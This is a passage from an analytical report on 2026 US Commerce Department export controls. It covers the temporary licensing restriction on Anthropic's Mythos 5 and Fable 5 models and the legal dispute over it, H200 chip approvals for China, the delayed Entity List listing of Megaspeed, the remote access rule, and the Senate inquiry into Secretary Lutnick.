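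On June 12 Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

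Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs a license. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to Freifeld of Reuters, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The warning followed the regulation's wording, and he didn't explain what those users would do with the models.

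#### Is using a model an export?

BIS had used such letters before, but according to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item or access to one as an export. A regulation about military intelligence in a few countries is also a strange basis for restricting every foreign national, including Canadians.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main legal problem. When an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But this applies only if the company releases the technology itself, and someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

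BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In June 2026 Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS didn't already have that power.

Commerce's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, it starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

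Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

#### The safeguards Lutnick accepted

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restriction, writing that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption covered organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained fully restricted.

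The clearest safeguard here is the list that controls who can use the model. Such a list makes sense for a tool that finds software flaws, because a company that runs a water system needs to find its own flaws before an attacker does. But the list does not repair the model's guardrails.

Commerce lifted the remaining limits on June 30, eighteen days after the first letter. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the decision to Commerce's review of the national security concerns. These accounts establish that officials were satisfied, but they don't explain what Anthropic had changed or show whether the models were any safer than on June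 12.

#### Safety regulation by other means

In effect, this was safety regulation, and people would call it that if it involved a drug. A government department decided that a product was too dangerous to offer to most of the world, threatened penalties, reviewed the product and then approved it.

The episode lacked most of the procedure that makes regulation tolerable to the people under it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models, S&P Global reported. His answer explained whose job it was but didn't quite establish that CAISI had tested the guardrails before Lutnick signed. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler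 denied that the decision rested on a phone call.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those conditions. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Axios called the result an "ad hoc regulatory regime".

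Defenders can say that Lutnick faced an emergency and used the tool he had. Mayer Brown, though skeptical of the legal theory, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The firm also suggests a narrower reading, that BIS was targeting dangerous outputs and wasn't claiming authority over AI models in general. A proper rule would have taken months, during which anyone who knew the trick could have used it. This is a persuasive defense of acting quickly on June 12, but less so of having no rule ready, because the center Lutnick renamed a year earlier was already studying this kind of risk.

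The approach remained officially voluntary after June. According to Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves in September. But the testing agreements no longer seem purely voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said he expected more rules on releases, but told another member that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

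The claim that dominance brings security held up less well. American models had alarmed Commerce because they were so capable. The remedy also undermined the department's efforts to sell American AI abroad. Companies were still applying to the AI exports program that month, and any foreign ministry considering an American package could see that one letter from Lutnick had cut off foreign users of two leading American models. A Chinese open model may be worse, but a ministry that downloads it can keep using it.

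## Enforcing chip export controls

Chips are harder to control than access to Anthropic's models was, because companies have already installed them in data centers around the world. The Action Plan recommended exploring ways to check where chips are, monitoring more closely what buyers do with them, controlling exports of parts for chipmaking machines, and getting allies to adopt matching rules.

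Location checks have produced few visible results. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that could help a data center's owner confirm where its chips were, but installing it is optional, and smugglers presumably wouldn't do so. BIS doesn't appear to have required anything similar.

The remote access rule of November 2026, the largest visible step on end-use monitoring, shifts much of the work to companies. It requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. These companies may catch buyers that BIS's few inspectors would miss, but they also have a financial interest in making the sale.

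The same rule tightens the conditions for foreign factories that make and package advanced chips. This controls finished chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't appear to have published the broad new controls on machine parts that the plan called for. BIS relies partly on threats in dealing with other governments, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. These threats may win cooperation, but allies have shown little sign yet of copying American rules.

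### Who decides

Under a 1995 executive order, BIS normally sends a license application to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, a Commerce official chairs a committee on the case and makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of more senior officials, then to cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The panel and the secretaries decide by majority vote. The whole process should take no more than 90 days.

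The outcome of an export license application depends heavily on the review policy for the item. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Approval is much more likely in practice under "case-by-case" review, where officials start with no presumption either way.

A separate committee, the End-User Review Committee, decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy are members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. Any member can propose a company. Adding a company takes a majority vote, and removing one takes a unanimous vote. BIS then writes the rule and publishes it in the Federal Register.

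Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was referring to that last step when he said "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Other departments can argue and vote, but Commerce runs the committee and issues the rule, so a reluctant Commerce Secretary can slow a listing in many ways.

### The decision to sell H200 chips to China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January the administration instead put a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they entered the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

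The H200 scores about 15,800 on BIS's performance formula, the same as the H100, but has much more memory. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export rules, scores about 2,400. So the decision let China buy an Nvidia chip with more than six times the processing power of the best one it could buy before.

In July 2025, when the government was about to allow H20 sales to China again, Lutnick argued for the sales on CNBC. He said that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that America should sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology. The idea is that programmers who have spent years with Nvidia's software will find it hard to switch to Huawei's chips, and that Huawei will have less money to improve those chips if it loses sales.

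This argument is reasonable for a weak chip but harder to make for the H200, which was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. A Chinese company can use H200s to train a strong model now, while the benefits of dependence come later, and only if China's government lets its companies stay dependent.

BIS changed its review policy in January 2026, moving the H200 and similar chips from an effective presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants had to show that:

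- the exports wouldn't reduce the supply of chips for American customers
- the Chinese buyer had procedures for compliance and for screening its own customers
- the chips had gone through independent testing in the United States

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026. That is nearly three times the number it later agreed to authorize for Qatar. The records, dated May 11, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped".

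| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These buyers account for 572,000 of the chips. The Pentagon has designated some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies.

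Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made the security objection most forcefully. In posts collected in Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026), he wrote that more than 30 percent of the chips were for designated military companies, and that every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". He doubted that Commerce had done a serious review and suspected it had taken Nvidia's word. It seems unlikely that the risk was low in every case, given who the buyers were.

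McGuire also pointed to a report in The Information that Commerce had approved some H200 licenses over the objections of State, Energy and the Pentagon. By his account, Commerce argued that the usual interagency review didn't apply to these chips. If that is right, Commerce removed the main check on its own judgment where other departments most wanted one. But the evidence is one news report and McGuire's reading of it, and senators would do well to ask how each department voted.

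The administration replies that the conditions protect national security. Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved about a quarter of that, which gives him some support, though some of the rest may still have been waiting for a decision.

The approvals may not have strengthened China much. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s there despite having some licenses. *I Have Nothing to Hide* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's latest financial forecast assumes no data center processor sales to China. The records are therefore better evidence of how Commerce judged risk than of what Chinese companies received. They don't show whether chips reached China later under amended licenses or through other countries.

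Even the cabinet seems unsure what the policy is. Bessent said in November that Trump had made it very clear China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). But Trump himself had approved the sale of the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, so Bessent may have misspoken.

### Megaspeed

Press reports have put Nvidia chip purchases by Megaspeed, a Singapore company, at over $4.8 billion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. Investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Lotz reported that US officials also suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence.

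The official part of this timeline comes from a joint statement by Commerce and the Justice Department, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The accounts of pressure on Lutnick come from unnamed sources who spoke to Curi and Caputo for *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
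|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; Commerce agents inspect a site and interview the chief executive | Joint statement |
| Fall 2025 | White House and intelligence officials begin pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act | Unnamed sources |
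| May 2026 | Lutnick receives a memo on Megaspeed overseen by Marco Rubio | Unnamed sources |
| November 5, 2026 | Bessent asks Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed isn't on the Entity List | Unnamed sources |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS files a rule listing Megaspeed and six other companies | Published rule |

Lutnick told Bessent he would look into it, according to the same sources. They said he had spent the past year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared they would escalate the trade war with China.

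On November 13 Bessent made the complaint on CNBC, saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months and that people would have to ask Commerce about its "internal processes". This is the best evidence of delay because it comes from a named cabinet member, though Bessent also had an interest in someone else being blamed.

His account doesn't explain why the End-User Review Committee didn't list Megaspeed. The Trade Representative doesn't normally sit on the committee, but State and Defense do, and Treasury sometimes does. If all three had voted to list the company, they would have had a majority of the five members. Either nobody forced a vote, or Commerce kept the matter from reaching one, or Treasury had no seat in this case. Bessent would share the blame only if nobody forced a vote.

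CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported that some former officials alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling and described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. In the network's later report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 3, 2026), one source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. According to Curi and Caputo, The New York Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened.

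Former staff, current insiders and the Treasury Secretary give much the same account. However, nobody has tested their claims under oath, and people who have left a department often think badly of it.

Commerce's answer is essentially the joint statement, which shows that the department investigated Megaspeed before Lutnick arrived and its agents inspected the company four months after he took office. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. A spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" about the department's work on diversion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). Megaspeed has said that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business, and that it hired outside lawyers to investigate them.

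Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the listing, so the delay may have let through few new chips sold directly by Nvidia. Unlike the Entity List, however, a company's own "no sell" list doesn't bind resellers or other American suppliers.

Waiting for the criminal case doesn't explain much of the delay either, because BIS can list a company for the risk it poses without proving a crime, as it did in November. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies, in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, are or will become involved in diversion, but it does not find that diversion took place. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November. BIS will review license applications for the seven companies under a presumption of denial.

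One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to news reports that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted American chips and promised to pursue every legal avenue.

Commerce filed the listing eighteen days after the Situation Room meeting, so paperwork evidently hadn't caused the earlier delay. Lutnick could also have acted faster by sending sellers a private letter, like the one he sent Anthropic in June, which needs no committee vote.

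#### Subsidiaries of listed companies

When restrictions list companies by name, an owner can avoid them by setting up another company. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with an affiliates rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China objected strongly, and the United States suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, under a trade truce.

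That suspension was due to expire on November 9, 2026, and the rule's status since then is unclear. On December 3, Ehsan still listed a suspended rule among the things that could decide Nvidia's future in China, so the government probably extended the suspension. If so, investigators still have to find each new subsidiary themselves.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia buys 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips and a company in Beijing uses them over the internet to train a model. No chip enters China, but the company gets most of the benefit of owning them.

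The remote access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers this case. A seller now needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

The rule also applies to data centers that take on such customers later. Data centers that had such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and those that don't get one face restrictions on future chips.

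BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows people, because it considers them less of a threat. But a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within hours. Someone will therefore have to check what the customer is running, which is harder than checking who the customer is.

A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm could. The exemption makes some sense for security, since Washington has more power over Microsoft than over a Malaysian firm, and it also helps American cloud companies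 win business.

The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It exempted close allies from most limits and capped sales to most other countries at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, unless a company earned special approval. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

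Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule wanted limits in place before chips spread to countries that couldn't monitor them, while critics thought it would push friendly governments toward Chinese suppliers. The new rule partly addresses the defenders' concern by restoring license requirements for five countries where the risk turned out to be high. But for about eighteen months after the May announcement, Commerce had no general replacement for the system it had dropped.

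Commerce's most important chip rule of the year came from outside the department, by its own account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated two days after Bessent's television interview, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies often draft rules under White House pressure, but they don't usually say in the press release that someone else wrote them. BIS may have wanted the Treasury and the council to take responsibility for a rule it disliked, or they may have wanted the credit.

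### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, is examining how Commerce handled Nvidia's exports and the risk of diversion. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, invited Lutnick to a public hearing on December 10. Lutnick agreed and then withdrew. Three people familiar with the talks said the White House had first told him not to attend, according to EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026).

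According to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026), Scott called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling", threatened to compel Lutnick to appear, and issued orders to preserve documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro. On December 2 the committee announced a compromise in which Lutnick would give a sworn, transcribed interview on December 17. Reporters said it would be behind closed doors. Other Republicans objected to the secrecy. Senator Thom Tillis said Lutnick should resign if he couldn't handle basic accountability.

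That evening Lutnick posted that he had "nothing to hide" and would see the senators on the 17th. *How Lutnick went from "no" to "LFG" on Jensen Huang testimony* (Kight, 2026) reports that the session will now be public and before the full committee, but that the format of the questions is still unsettled. The December 17 date still stood on December 4, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had answered lawmakers' questions on December 1 and 3.

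According to Stanciuc, who cites CNBC, House Democrats have opened a separate inquiry into whether Lutnick considered the business interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, his old firm, when he made decisions on chip exports. His sons have taken over the firm. The Democrats haven't published a finding. Lutnick has publicly responded to the scrutiny by saying he has nothing to hide.

Prosecutors are also investigating possible chip smuggling to China. Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness in those cases but is not their focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).
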